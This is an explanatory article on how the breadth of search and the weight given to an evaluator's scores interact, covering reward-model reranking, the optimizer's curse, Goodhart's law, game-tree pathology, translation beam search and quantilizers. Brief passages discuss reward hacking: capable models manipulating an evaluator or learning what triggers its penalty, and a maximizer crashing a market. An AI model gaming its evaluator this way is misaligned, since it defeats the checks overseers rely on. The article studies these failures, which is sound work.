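# Search effort and evaluator trust as separate settings in AI systems

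## The two settings and why they interact

Many AI systems produce several candidates, such as possible answers to a question, moves in a game or translations of a sentence, then score them and act on the one with the highest score. The *generator*, often a language model, produces the candidates, and the *evaluator* scores them. The evaluator may be a set of software tests, a human judge, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict human preferences. The score only approximates the *true objective*, which is what the designers want, such as a correct answer or a won game.

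*Search effort* is the strength of the selection. It grows with the number of candidates, the depth of look-ahead or the length of training against the score. Increasing it takes more computing time. The *trust setting* is any parameter that fixes how far the scores may influence the choice, and it reflects an opinion of the evaluator. The two settings interact because comparing more candidates creates more chances for the evaluator to overrate one, and a greatly overrated candidate is more likely to be chosen.

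### A reranking system

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built a system in which these parts are easy to identify. The generator is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model given school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark to solve. The evaluator is the OASST reward model. The true objective is a correct final answer, which the researchers could check afterwards but the system could not. For each problem, the system draws N responses and returns the one the evaluator scores highest, a method called *best-of-N*. With N = 1 there is no selection, so the output follows the *base distribution*, the generator's own distribution of responses.

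The researchers raised N in steps from 1 to 512. Accuracy climbed to 79.3 percent and then fell to 71.5 percent at N = 512, even though the winning score cannot fall as N grows. They then added a trust setting, λ. A second network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When its error on a new response is large, the reward model probably can't judge that response well, so the system subtracts λ times the error from the score. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at N = 512. On one problem, the penalty moved a long, wrong answer from first of 1,000 to 996th, and on another it moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first.

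So the benefit of extra search depended on λ. Yu and colleagues also varied the weight at N = 512 from 0 (the reward model alone) to 1 (the penalty alone). Accuracy rose from 71.2 percent at 0 to 76.0 at 0.4 and 81.0 at 0.8, then fell to 79.8 at 1. The best weight depends on the task, though. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of harder and mostly non-mathematical tasks, ignoring the reward model's scores worked best. At N = 512, the penalty alone gave 22.1 percent, the combination 11.0 and the reward model alone 1.7.

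### The optimizer's curse

In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, described the statistical effect behind this and named it the *optimizer's curse*. An analyst estimates the values of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is too high, even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

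Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that needs only two inequalities. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Let c be the chosen option, which has the highest estimate, and b the option that is really best. Then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than c. The estimates don't affect which option is b, so its error, V_b − μ_b, averages zero. The average disappointment, V_c − μ_c, is therefore at least zero, and it is positive whenever noise can change which option has the highest estimate.

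With three options of equal true value and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average; with ten options, it is too high by 1.54. The overestimate is largest when the options are equal, because differences in true value help the best option win on merit. These differences help less than the 2006 article suggested, because its simulation contained an error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. For options worth −1, 0 and 1, the average overestimate is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported. For options worth −2, 0 and 2, the analyst picks the best one 92 percent of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.21 on average.

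An error that affects all candidates equally, such as two points added to every score, does not change which one is selected. Arbuzov (2026) notes this in *Decision System Engineering* for leaderboards on which the same judges score every model. Only the part of the error that differs between candidates gives any of them an advantage.

### Selection with normal errors

The curse grows with search effort. Suppose, for example, that each candidate's true quality and the evaluator's error are independent and standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that the score is their sum. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the average highest of N standard normal draws as 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. For N = 1,000 it is about 3.24. Multiplying these by √2 gives expected winning scores of 2.18, 3.55 and 4.58.

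On average, true quality and error each account for half of a score, because they have the same variance and enter the score in the same way. The winner's expected true quality is therefore 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29, with an equal expected error in each case. In general, the expected share of a score that comes from true quality equals the *reliability* R, the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the scores. Arbuzov puts the overestimate at √(V(1 − R)) times the expected maximum of N standard normals, where V is the variance of the error. With V = 1, R = ½ and N = 10, this is also 1.09.

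Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derived the same rule for systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps whichever version scores best on a small test set. They checked it by also scoring every version on 600 questions not used in the selection. When the test set had 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average version in its round was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. The predicted percentages differed from the observed ones by an average of 6.4 percentage points when the prediction assumed normally distributed effects, and 3.4 points when it used the actual distribution.

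A designer who knows that half of every score is luck might multiply all the scores by one half. The winner's discounted score is then a fair estimate of its quality, but the winner stays the same, because if 3.5 beats 3.0, then 1.75 beats 1.5. Gelman (2026) makes a similar point about the name in *The optimizer's curse*. The optimizer need not be deciding badly, and the error is in the naive estimate of how well things will turn out.

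In this example, more search never lowers the winner's quality, which more than doubles between N = 10 and N = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that expected quality rises linearly with the score when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If a system's accuracy falls as N grows, its errors must be of a different kind.

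Even rare evaluator errors can change which candidate wins. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 happens to hit a flaw in the evaluator and scores 10 although its true quality is −2. The chance that at least one such candidate appears is about 1 percent among ten candidates and about 63 percent among 1,000, and whenever one appears, it wins.

| N | Winning score, normal errors | Its true quality | Winning score, with the flaw | Its true quality |
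|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −0.42 |

At N = 1,000 the score is the highest yet, but the output is worse than a single random draw, whose expected quality is 0. This stage, where more search raises the score but lowers the true objective, is called *overoptimization*. Gao and colleagues measured curves of this shape with real reward models. The designer can reduce N to 100 and give up the better candidates that a wider search would have found. The designer can also keep N at 1,000 and change how the scores affect the choice, though shrinking all the scores equally would not work.

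### Where trust can act

Applying the same discount to every score has no effect as long as the system compares scores only with each other. The system can make discounting matter in four ways: by discounting candidates unequally, weighing the scores against a prior, leaving part of the choice to chance, or requiring the winner's score to meet a fixed standard.

Discounting some scores more than others makes sense when some are more reliable. If true quality again follows a standard normal distribution, a candidate's expected quality is its score divided by 1 + σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the error in that score. A candidate with a score of 3.0 and σ = 0.5 has an expected quality of 3.0 / 1.25 = 2.4. Another with a score of 3.5 and σ = 2 has an expected quality of only 3.5 / 5 = 0.7, despite its higher score. The penalty of Yu and colleagues is a rougher version of this correction.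 The general method is called *pessimism*, and it lowers each candidate's score in proportion to the uncertainty. If the system subtracts λσ from each score here, the candidate with 3.0 wins when λ exceeds one third.

A prior is an expectation about quality from before the scores came in. The remedy in the 2006 article was of this kind: work out the expected true value of each option given both the prior and the estimates, and choose by that. If the probabilities are right, the disappointment vanishes on average. Ben-Haim raises the obvious practical objection, which is where the probabilities are to come from. For language models the base distribution can serve as one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, start from the standard problem of maximizing the score minus β times the departure from the base distribution. The solution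 gives each response a probability proportional to

(base probability) × exp(score / β)

Here β is the trust setting. Suppose one response has a base probability of 10 percent, another has 1 percent, and the rarer one scores one point higher. At β = 1, the common response is still 3.7 times as likely to be the output. At β = 0.25, the rarer one is 5.5 times as likely. Dividing all scores by the same number now has a large effect, because the scores are weighed against the base probabilities.

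That formula also makes the choice random. A system can do the same with a finite set of candidates by picking each with probability proportional to exp(score / T), where T is a *temperature*. Between scores of 3.5 and 3.0, the higher one wins 62 percent of the time at T = 1 and over 99 percent of the time at T = 0.1. Randomness weakens the effect of the evaluator's good judgements as well as its errors. In the example with the flaw, where one of 1,000 candidates has a false score of 10, that candidate still wins about 89 percent of the time at T = 1. At T = 2 its share falls to about 10 percent, but the system's other choices then have an expected quality of only about 0.5, against 2.29 for the highest-scoring of the other candidates. A penalty aimed at the one bad candidate would sacrifice far less quality, provided the system can recognise it.

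The remaining option is to require the winner to clear a bar. If it fails, the system keeps what it had, draws again or hands the case to a person. Arbuzov treats this as a different rule from taking the maximum, with different weaknesses. Shifting all scores together doesn't change which candidate wins, but it can change whether the winner clears a fixed bar. With a bar at 2, a winner with a score of 3.5 passes, but if all scores are halved, its score falls to 1.75 and it fails.

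Hu and Tang calculate how large a measured gain a system should require before it accepts a change it has proposed to itself. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposed change, s the spread of the true effects and e the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the errors are independent, the measured gain should exceed −μe²/s². For example, if changes lower accuracy by 2 points on average, with a spread of 2 points and a measurement error of 4, the threshold is 8 points. The usual practice of accepting any positive gain is right only if the average change is neutral, but in their runs most changes after the first round were harmful.

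None of the stricter bars that Hu and Tang tested did better over whole runs than accepting any measured gain. The formula assumes fresh test questions for each decision, but most systems reuse the same ones. Hu and Tang suggest that, with reused questions, the current version's lucky score may already make it harder for new versions to be accepted, though their data do not settle this.

### Measuring search effort

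Search effort has no natural unit. Its measures include the number of candidates, the width of a beam (how many partial candidates a search keeps), the depth of a game tree and the number of training steps, and none of these converts into another. Language model researchers therefore often use the *KL divergence* from the base distribution. To compute it, they take the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is than it was under the base distribution, then average over the outputs the system now gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

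For best-of-N there is a well-known formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If all possible responses are ranked by score, the winner, meaning the best of N draws, has a position u in that ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere. The winner lies below a given u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N, so the density of its position is N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u for the winner is −1/N.

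At N = 64 the formula gives 3.17 nats, at N = 1,000 about 5.9, and at N = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, about 10. The growth is slow because each further nat requires nearly three times as many candidates. The derivation doesn't depend on whether the scores are any good, so KL divergence measures only how hard the system has selected. An evaluator that assigned every response a fixed random number would also produce 3.17 nats at N = 64.

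For several years researchers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. As N grows, best-of-N soon returns the good one almost every time. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation above fails in this case because many of the N draws are identical. The gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 64 is below 0.01 nats. The formula is therefore close for long free-form answers but can be far off for yes-or-no questions.

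The same number of nats can also represent different amounts of search effort in different methods. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which trains the generator on the scores, and found that reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence for a similar gain. A generator can drift far in ways unrelated to the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. The researchers advise against using KL to compare search effort across methods, though it works well within a single method.

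### Four ways for a score to fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it into four effects, and the trust setting influences some of them more than others.

The *regressional* effect is the same as the optimizer's curse. Selecting on an imperfect score also selects on its noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable, and in the example with normal errors it makes only the forecast inaccurate. The *extremal* effect occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds. They give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above those it was built for. The candidate with the false score of 10 is a crude case of this effect, and Gao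 and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality they measured mainly to it. A penalty on unfamiliar candidates directly targets the extremal effect.

The *causal* effect occurs when acting on the score breaks its link with the goal. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers run long, but padding an answer adds no information. A padded answer can look ordinary, so a penalty on unfamiliarity may well miss it. The *adversarial* effect requires another agent with its own aims, like the people in a story from colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator in this way, and warned that their results might not apply to models that could. Such an agent could also learn what triggers the penalty.

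Less search weakens all four effects, so it is appealing as a safeguard, but it also makes the system miss good candidates it would have found. The designer of a plain best-of-N system can weaken the effects only by lowering N, because N sets both how many chances the generator has to produce a good answer and how much the evaluator's errors affect the output. Theorists have since proved that N has this double role. The builders of chess programs and translation systems had the same problem long before reward models existed. Can a system instead search as widely as its budget allows while a separate setting limits the weight of the scores?

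## Game search and translation search before 2020

### Shannon's chess program

From the beginning, chess programmers could set search and evaluation separately. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed a program with two parts. One searches every legal sequence of moves to a fixed depth. The other, the *evaluation function*, scores the positions at the end of those sequences. Shannon's example function counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The score is White's total minus Black's.

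The program then works backwards from these scores. At Black's turns it assumes the reply with the lowest score, and at White's turns it takes the move with the highest. This procedure is called *minimax*. In Shannon's illustration White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Searching deeper takes much more time, though. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side produces about a billion positions, and evaluating them at a millionth of a second each would take over 16 minutes.

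Shannon wrote that changing the depth, or adding and removing terms in the evaluation function, would easily adjust the program's strength. Two of his other suggestions, unlike these changes, limit how far the program relies on a given evaluator. The first addresses his point that scores mean nothing in the middle of an exchange. For example, when White's queen captures Black's, White is a queen ahead only until Black recaptures. The program should therefore continue each line until no piece is under immediate threat, for at least two moves and perhaps at most ten, and apply the evaluator only then. He also suggested choosing at random among moves with nearly equal scores. His purpose was to stop an opponent from winning the same game repeatedly, but a wider definition of "nearly equal" also gives small differences in score less influence.

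For the next thirty years, most work went into searching deeper. Nau (1982) wrote in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* that until recently almost everyone had believed deeper search improves decisions. Experience with chess and checkers programs supported this belief, and Plaat (1996) still stated it as a general rule in *Research & Re-search*.

### Deeper search, worse moves

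Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently tried to calculate how much minimax improves with deeper search, and both found that it could get worse. *The Nature of Minimax Search* (Beal, 1999) includes an edited version of Beal's 1980 analysis, in which he concluded that scores backed up from deeper positions are slightly less trustworthy than the evaluator's direct scores.

Suppose that every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, and won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If 38.2 percent of positions are lost, that share stays the same at every level, because 0.618 × 0.618 = 0.382. Suppose also that the evaluator misjudges one position in ten, at random. When the program judges a position by looking at its two successors,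 there are three cases:

- The position is lost (38.2 percent of cases). Both successors are won for the opponent, and misjudging either one makes the position look won. The chance of an error is 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent.
- The position is won, but only one move wins (47.2 percent). The position looks lost if the evaluator misjudges the winning move and judges the other correctly, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent.
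- Both moves win (14.6 percent). The evaluator has to misjudge both, which has a chance of 1 percent.

The average error is 0.382 × 19 + 0.472 × 9 + 0.146 × 1, or 11.7 percent, so one step of look-ahead raises the error above the evaluator's own 10 percent. The increase comes from the lost positions, where overrating a single move is enough to produce a wrong judgement. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that minimax repeats the selection at every level.

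The figures below come from repeating the calculation with separate error rates for won and lost positions. The last column covers choices between one winning and one losing move, with a random choice when the two look alike.

| Search depth | Average error in the moves' scores | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 16.0% | 82.0% |
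| 5 | 19.3% | 81.0% |
| 6 | 21.0% | 76.1% |
| 7 | 25.4% | 75.2% |

Nau called game trees *pathological* when deeper search worsens decisions. According to *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004), the error in this kind of model converges to 50 percent as search depth increases, so the choice becomes nearly random.

A real evaluator should become more accurate as the end of the game approaches, so Nau tested whether pathology would still appear in a playable game that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had invented to study search efficiency. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. The first player cuts it vertically into equal parts and keeps one, the second cuts what remains horizontally and keeps one, and they continue until a single square is left. A one is a win for the player who moved last. A natural evaluator counts the squares that favour a given player,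 and its accuracy rises sharply towards the end. Pathology still appeared once the games were long enough.

Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, simulated 3,200 games for each setting and found that deeper search also led to worse decisions when each turn offered more choices. With two choices per turn and seven moves left, the share of correct decisions rose from 76.2 percent at depth 1 to 81.1 percent at depth 5. With five choices per turn, it fell from 59.4 to 53.8 percent over the same depths, then jumped to 100 percent at depth 6, where the search reached boards that the evaluator could judge perfectly. A program that can search nearly to the end of the game should therefore do so, but extra depth that stops short of that can make its decisions worse.

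Nau also proved a theorem about the cause. If an evaluator gives its highest score often enough, and the positions at a level are sufficiently independent, deeper search makes it increasingly likely that every available move receives that score. The program then has to choose at random. Pearl showed that preventing this in one class of games requires the evaluator's error to fall by more than half with each additional level.

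### Repairing the evaluator

Pearl's analysis also suggested that early endings in real games, such as checkmate, could offset the errors that minimax adds. The scores of these positions, called *traps*, are exact, and a deeper search finds more of them.

The board-cutting game never ends early, but some positions are already decided. If one row contains only ones, the player who cuts horizontally can always keep that row, and the opponent's vertical cuts only shorten it. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a 1985 workshop paper that went online much later, Abramson (2013) built an evaluator that gave the highest or lowest possible score to positions with such rows, or with winning columns or diagonals. It scored all other positions by counting ones, as before.

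For each setting and search depth, Abramson played 100 random games between a player who looked ahead and one who considered only the next move. Both players used the same evaluator. The new evaluator was not pathological in any setting where the old one was. It also improved results in settings where deeper search had already helped. In one such setting, a player looking 10 levels into a 12-level game won 66 of 100 games with the old evaluator and 90 with the new one.

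Abramson acknowledged a flaw in the comparison. The new evaluator favoured the horizontal player because it counted diagonals as wins only for that side, so the wins were only partly due to better evaluation. Still, a constant advantage does not easily explain why the decline with depth disappeared. The repair made a small part of the evaluator exact, without adding a trust setting, and more search became useful again.

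### Other ways to combine the scores

Minimax is the right way to combine exact scores. When the scores are estimates, it still treats the best-looking move's score as correct and ignores the alternatives. Abramson called this a "cardinal sin of statistics", because the program computes a function of estimates when it should estimate the function.

Pearl suggested treating each score as a probability of winning. If two moves have independent winning chances of 0.6 and 0.5, minimax gives the position a value of 0.6. The *product rule* gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the chance that at least one of the moves wins. The rule for combining scores therefore determines how much the program relies on the highest score, and programmers can change the rule without changing the search depth.

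In *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, another paper from 1985, Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (2013) compared minimax with the product rule and with an intermediate rule between the two. They used 1,600 boards for most comparisons and played each board twice, so that each player moved first once. They counted only the boards on which the same player won both games. In Pearl's game at depth 8, the intermediate rule beat minimax on 236 of 305 such boards (77.4 percent), and the product rule beat minimax on 68.8 percent. At depth 3, though, minimax beat the product rule.

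These gains did not carry over to every game. Both alternatives did somewhat worse than minimax in a related game with a specially designed evaluator, and minimax did markedly better in a student's experiments with Othello. Better individual decisions also don't guarantee many more wins. In his 1983 paper, Nau found that the product rule chose correctly much more often than minimax in pathological games but won only slightly more games in a 3,200-game tournament.

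The alternatives use the scores more carefully, but they also leave less computing time for searching deeper, which is a serious drawback in games like chess. Game programs use *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips branches that cannot change the minimax result. Under the product rule, every position affects the result, so a program cannot skip those branches without changing the answer.

In *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching*, a 1986 paper, Chi and Nau (2013) looked for a way to choose between the minimax and product rules in advance. They measured how often an evaluator gets a pair of positions the wrong way round, using what they called the *rate of heuristic flaw*. Among pairs where the position with the higher or equal score is lost, this is the share where the other position is won. They estimated the rate for small versions of kalah, a game of capturing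 stones, and then had the two rules play each other at search depths 2 to 7.

| Game | Rate of heuristic flaw | Which rule did better |
|---|---|---|
| Kalah without early endings | 0.230 | Minimax at every depth except 4, where the result was unclear |
| Ordinary kalah | 0.263 | Product at depths 2, 4, 6 and 7; minimax at 3 |
| Kalah without extra turns | 0.295 | Product at every depth |

As predicted, the rule that relies less on the evaluator's top choice did better the more often the evaluator misranked positions. But three variants of one game are weak evidence, and computing the misranking rate exactly requires searching the games to the end. The experiment contradicted the theory of traps, which predicted that removing early endings would hurt minimax, when in fact it helped.

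### Why most real games escape

Chess programs kept improving as they searched deeper, so the theorists had to explain what their models lacked. In real games, positions that arise from the same parent tend to have similar values, because one move rarely changes a position much. Beal later found that adding this clustering to his model was enough to make minimax improve the evaluations, and the improvement grew with depth.

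In an extreme version of the small tree, sibling positions always have the same true value, so a won position always has two winning moves. The evaluator still errs 10 percent of the time, but a won position now looks lost only if both of its successors are misjudged. After two levels of backing up, the average error falls to 2.8 percent, compared with 14.1 percent in the original tree, because similar positions act like repeated measurements of the same thing. Real games lie somewhere between this extreme, where the choice of move doesn't matter, and the original tree. Nau found a similar effect in simulations. He changed the board-cutting game so that neighbouring squares tended to have the same value, and with five choices per turn the share of correct decisions rose from 96.9 percent at depth 1 to 99.8 percent at depth 5.

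*Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) offers an explanation that does not require siblings to be similar. Its model replaces wins and losses with real numbers and treats the evaluator's error as normally distributed noise. Early in a game most positions are close to even, so a small error can make a slightly lost position look won. Further down the tree more positions are clearly won or lost, and the same noise rarely changes which they appear to be. The evaluator therefore distinguishes wins from losses more accurately with depth, even though its noise stays constant. The model was not pathological with real numbers, but became pathological when the evaluator could return only a few different scores. Minimax removes the extreme values at each level, so an evaluator with few scores soon has only two left.

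Beal also reports a 1994 finding that minimax can improve play even when the evaluator returns random numbers. The usual explanation is that a position with more available moves has more chances of a high random number, so the search favours such positions, and having more moves available is an advantage in chess.

In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) brought together the competing explanations of pathology and attributed it mainly to three factors: a high branching factor (many moves per position), low similarity between nearby positions, and low *granularity* (the evaluator can return few different scores). They also tested two chess endgames, a modified kalah, and the 8-puzzle (a sliding-tile game for one player). All of them contained situations in which looking further ahead made decisions worse. Pathology therefore also occurs in real games,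 though it affects particular positions more than whole games.

The 8-puzzle is relevant to systems that rerank answers or translations because neither involves an opponent. In *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search*, Tavčar (2012) simulated one-player trees in which the program takes the highest score at every level, with 10,000 trees for each combination of branching factor, granularity and similarity between sibling positions. Similarity had the largest effect. When sibling positions were independent, deeper search was harmful for most branching factors and granularities. This harm mostly disappeared when siblings were as similar as possible.

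### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax programs examine every move to a given depth unless they can prove that a branch is irrelevant. *Monte Carlo tree search*, which later game programs combined with neural networks, adds one position at a time and spends more effort on moves that have done well so far. Its most common version, UCT, chooses the next move to explore by the highest value of

average result + c × √(log n / m)

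where n is the number of visits to the current position and m the number of visits to the position after the move. The constant c determines how far past results steer the search. With a small c, the program concentrates on moves with high averages. With a large c, it spreads its visits almost evenly.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether UCT could also get worse with more search. They generated artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*, the chance that an alternative to a winning move loses. At a rate of 1, every position that can be won has exactly one winning move. They played 500 games per setting, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 search steps. At a rate of 1, more search eventually worsened the choice of first move whatever the other settings. At 0.9, this depended on the branching factor and on UCT's exploration constant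 c, and at 0.5 it hardly happened. In samples of about 20,000 chess positions each, 40 to 50 percent had an estimated critical rate above 0.9.

Giving the scores less influence made matters worse here. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that, at a critical rate of 1, a large enough c produces pathology even if the evaluator judges every position perfectly. UCT values a move by the average of all the positions explored after it. When a large c spreads the search evenly, the proportion of won positions after a good first move becomes nearly the same as after a bad one as the tree deepens, so the averages no longer show which move is better. The proof requires c to be above 8,500 for a search of 1,000 positions, but the experiments showed the effect at much lower values.

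UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's original game, and the researchers left open whether pathology occurs in real applications. They recommended plotting decision quality against the amount of search before relying on UCT in a new domain. That plot would have revealed every failure described so far, provided the designer had an independent way to tell which decisions were good.

### Reranking with tuned weights

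Researchers in speech recognition and translation could check their systems' outputs against transcripts and translations made by people. These systems also separated search effort from trust in the evaluator more completely than game programs did. Around 1990, speech researchers began to use *n-best lists*. A fast model proposes the N most likely transcriptions of a recording, and slower, more accurate models then rescore them. N sets the search effort, and each model's weight sets how much its scores count.

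Statistical translation systems adopted the same design. For each candidate translation e of a sentence f, a *log-linear* model adds up the scores of several evaluators:

score(e, f) = λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + …

One evaluator h might estimate whether the translation preserves the meaning, another might estimate whether it is fluent, and a third might count its words. The weights λ are trust settings. Only their ratios matter, so raising one weight gives that evaluator's scores, including any errors, more influence.

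In 2003 Franz Och's *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* showed how to set the weights on a translation system's scores by the quality of the final translations. Suppose three candidate translations have scores for meaning and fluency of (−4, −9), (−6, −6) and (−10, −5). If meaning has a weight of 1 and fluency a weight of λ, their totals are −4 − 9λ, −6 − 6λ and −10 − 5λ. The first candidate has the highest total when λ is below 2/3, the second when it is between 2/3 and 4, and the third when it is above 4. The output doesn't change within each interval, so a program needs to test only one value in each. Och's method finds the values of the weight at which the output changes for all sentences in a held-out set, counts the translation errors in each interval and keeps the best weight. It then repeats this for another weight or combination of weights.

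Although the list length N and the weights are separate parameters, the best weights depend on which candidates are available. Weights tuned on a short list may give a very high score to a bad translation that was not on the list. Och's procedure therefore searches again with the new weights, adds the translations it finds to the old list and retunes, until no new ones appear. In effect, searching again exposes the evaluator's mistakes, and retuning corrects for them. The correction is only as good as the measure of translation quality used for tuning. Och found that tuning for an automatic measure usually gave the best test results on that same measure.

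### Wider beams, worse translations

Neural translation systems, which became standard around 2016, dropped most of these weights. A single network gives a probability for each next word, and the score of a translation is the product of these probabilities. The generator and the evaluator are therefore the same network. The usual search method, *beam search*, extends partial translations one word at a time and keeps only the best few, with the number set by the beam width.

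In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles tested beam widths of up to 1,000 on eight language pairs. In almost every case, quality rose to a peak and then declined as the beam widened. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Quality declined mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

A wide beam can choose an empty translation over a good one. Suppose each word of a good 20-word translation has a probability of 0.8, so the whole translation has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent. If the network gives a probability of 2 percent to ending the sentence immediately, the empty translation scores higher. A narrow beam drops the empty translation at the first step because several possible first words are more probable than stopping, but a wide beam keeps it, and it eventually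 outranks the good translation.

In their 2019 paper *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found the most probable translation, according to their model, of every sentence in an English–German test set. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores translations from 0 to 100 based on overlap with human translations.

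| Search | BLEU | Sentences where search missed the highest score | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The ordinary system worked because its search usually failed to find the translation that the evaluator network scored highest. Limiting the search protected the output from the network's errors, although nobody had chosen the beam width for that purpose. The system had no setting for how much to trust the network's scores, and using a beam width of 10 instead of exact search clearly served as a substitute.

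One way to correct the evaluator is to divide the logarithm of a translation's probability by the translation's length in words. Koehn and Knowles found that this raised the best achievable quality for five of the eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in most cases. Quality still fell with wider beams, so the correction removed only part of the error.

In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, also from 2019, Eldan Cohen and Christopher Beck tried a limit that was set separately from search effort. They noticed that the bad outputs chosen by wide beams often began with a very improbable word and continued with highly probable ones, so they prohibited any step whose probability fell too far below that of the best alternative. With this limit, widening the beam no longer reduced quality.

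### Reranking with learned metrics

Translation researchers later returned to reranking with new evaluators called *learned metrics*, such as COMET and BLEURT. These are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations, and their scores match those ratings much better than BLEU scores do. A system can use a learned metric to score each candidate translation directly and pick the best, or to compare each candidate with all the others and return the one with the highest average score. The second method, *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, favours translations that resemble many of the alternatives, so a single odd candidate is less likely to be chosen.

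Both methods can produce better translations. In 2022 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google found that human raters preferred translations chosen with BLEURT in this way to those from beam search, although the network gave them much lower probabilities. But the selection also favoured translations with errors that the metrics missed. In the same year Chantal Amrhein and Rico Sennrich used minimum Bayes risk decoding to look for such weaknesses in COMET, and found that the metric was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Training COMET on additional artificial examples of these errors did not fully solve the problem.

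A metric used to select the best output overestimates that output's quality, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Evaluating the output with a different metric does not necessarily avoid the problem. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Geza Kovacs, Daniel Deutsch and Markus Freitag, 2024) compared metric scores with human ratings and found that the selection metric overestimated the quality of the chosen translations, as did other neural metrics that were not used in the selection. Metrics trained on similar data can share errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. Selecting with several metrics reduced the bias, and human raters judged the resulting translations better than those chosen with a single metric.

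## Proposals to limit optimization, 2015 to 2025

Game and translation researchers could check their systems afterwards by counting wins or asking human raters. From 2015, researchers concerned about more capable AI systems wanted guarantees in advance, because a single bad action might do too much damage. They also assumed that nobody would know exactly where the evaluator was wrong.

### The quantilizer

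In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative to a maximizer, which takes the action with the highest score. Her *quantilizer* starts with a base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. With that distribution, the system imitates people at q = 1 and becomes a maximizer as q approaches 0, so q is a trust setting. In MIRI's example of the danger, a system is told to make money on the stock market, and its score ignores whether it causes a crash. If crashing the market is the most profitable plan, a maximizer will do it, but a quantilizer seldom will because people seldom take such actions.

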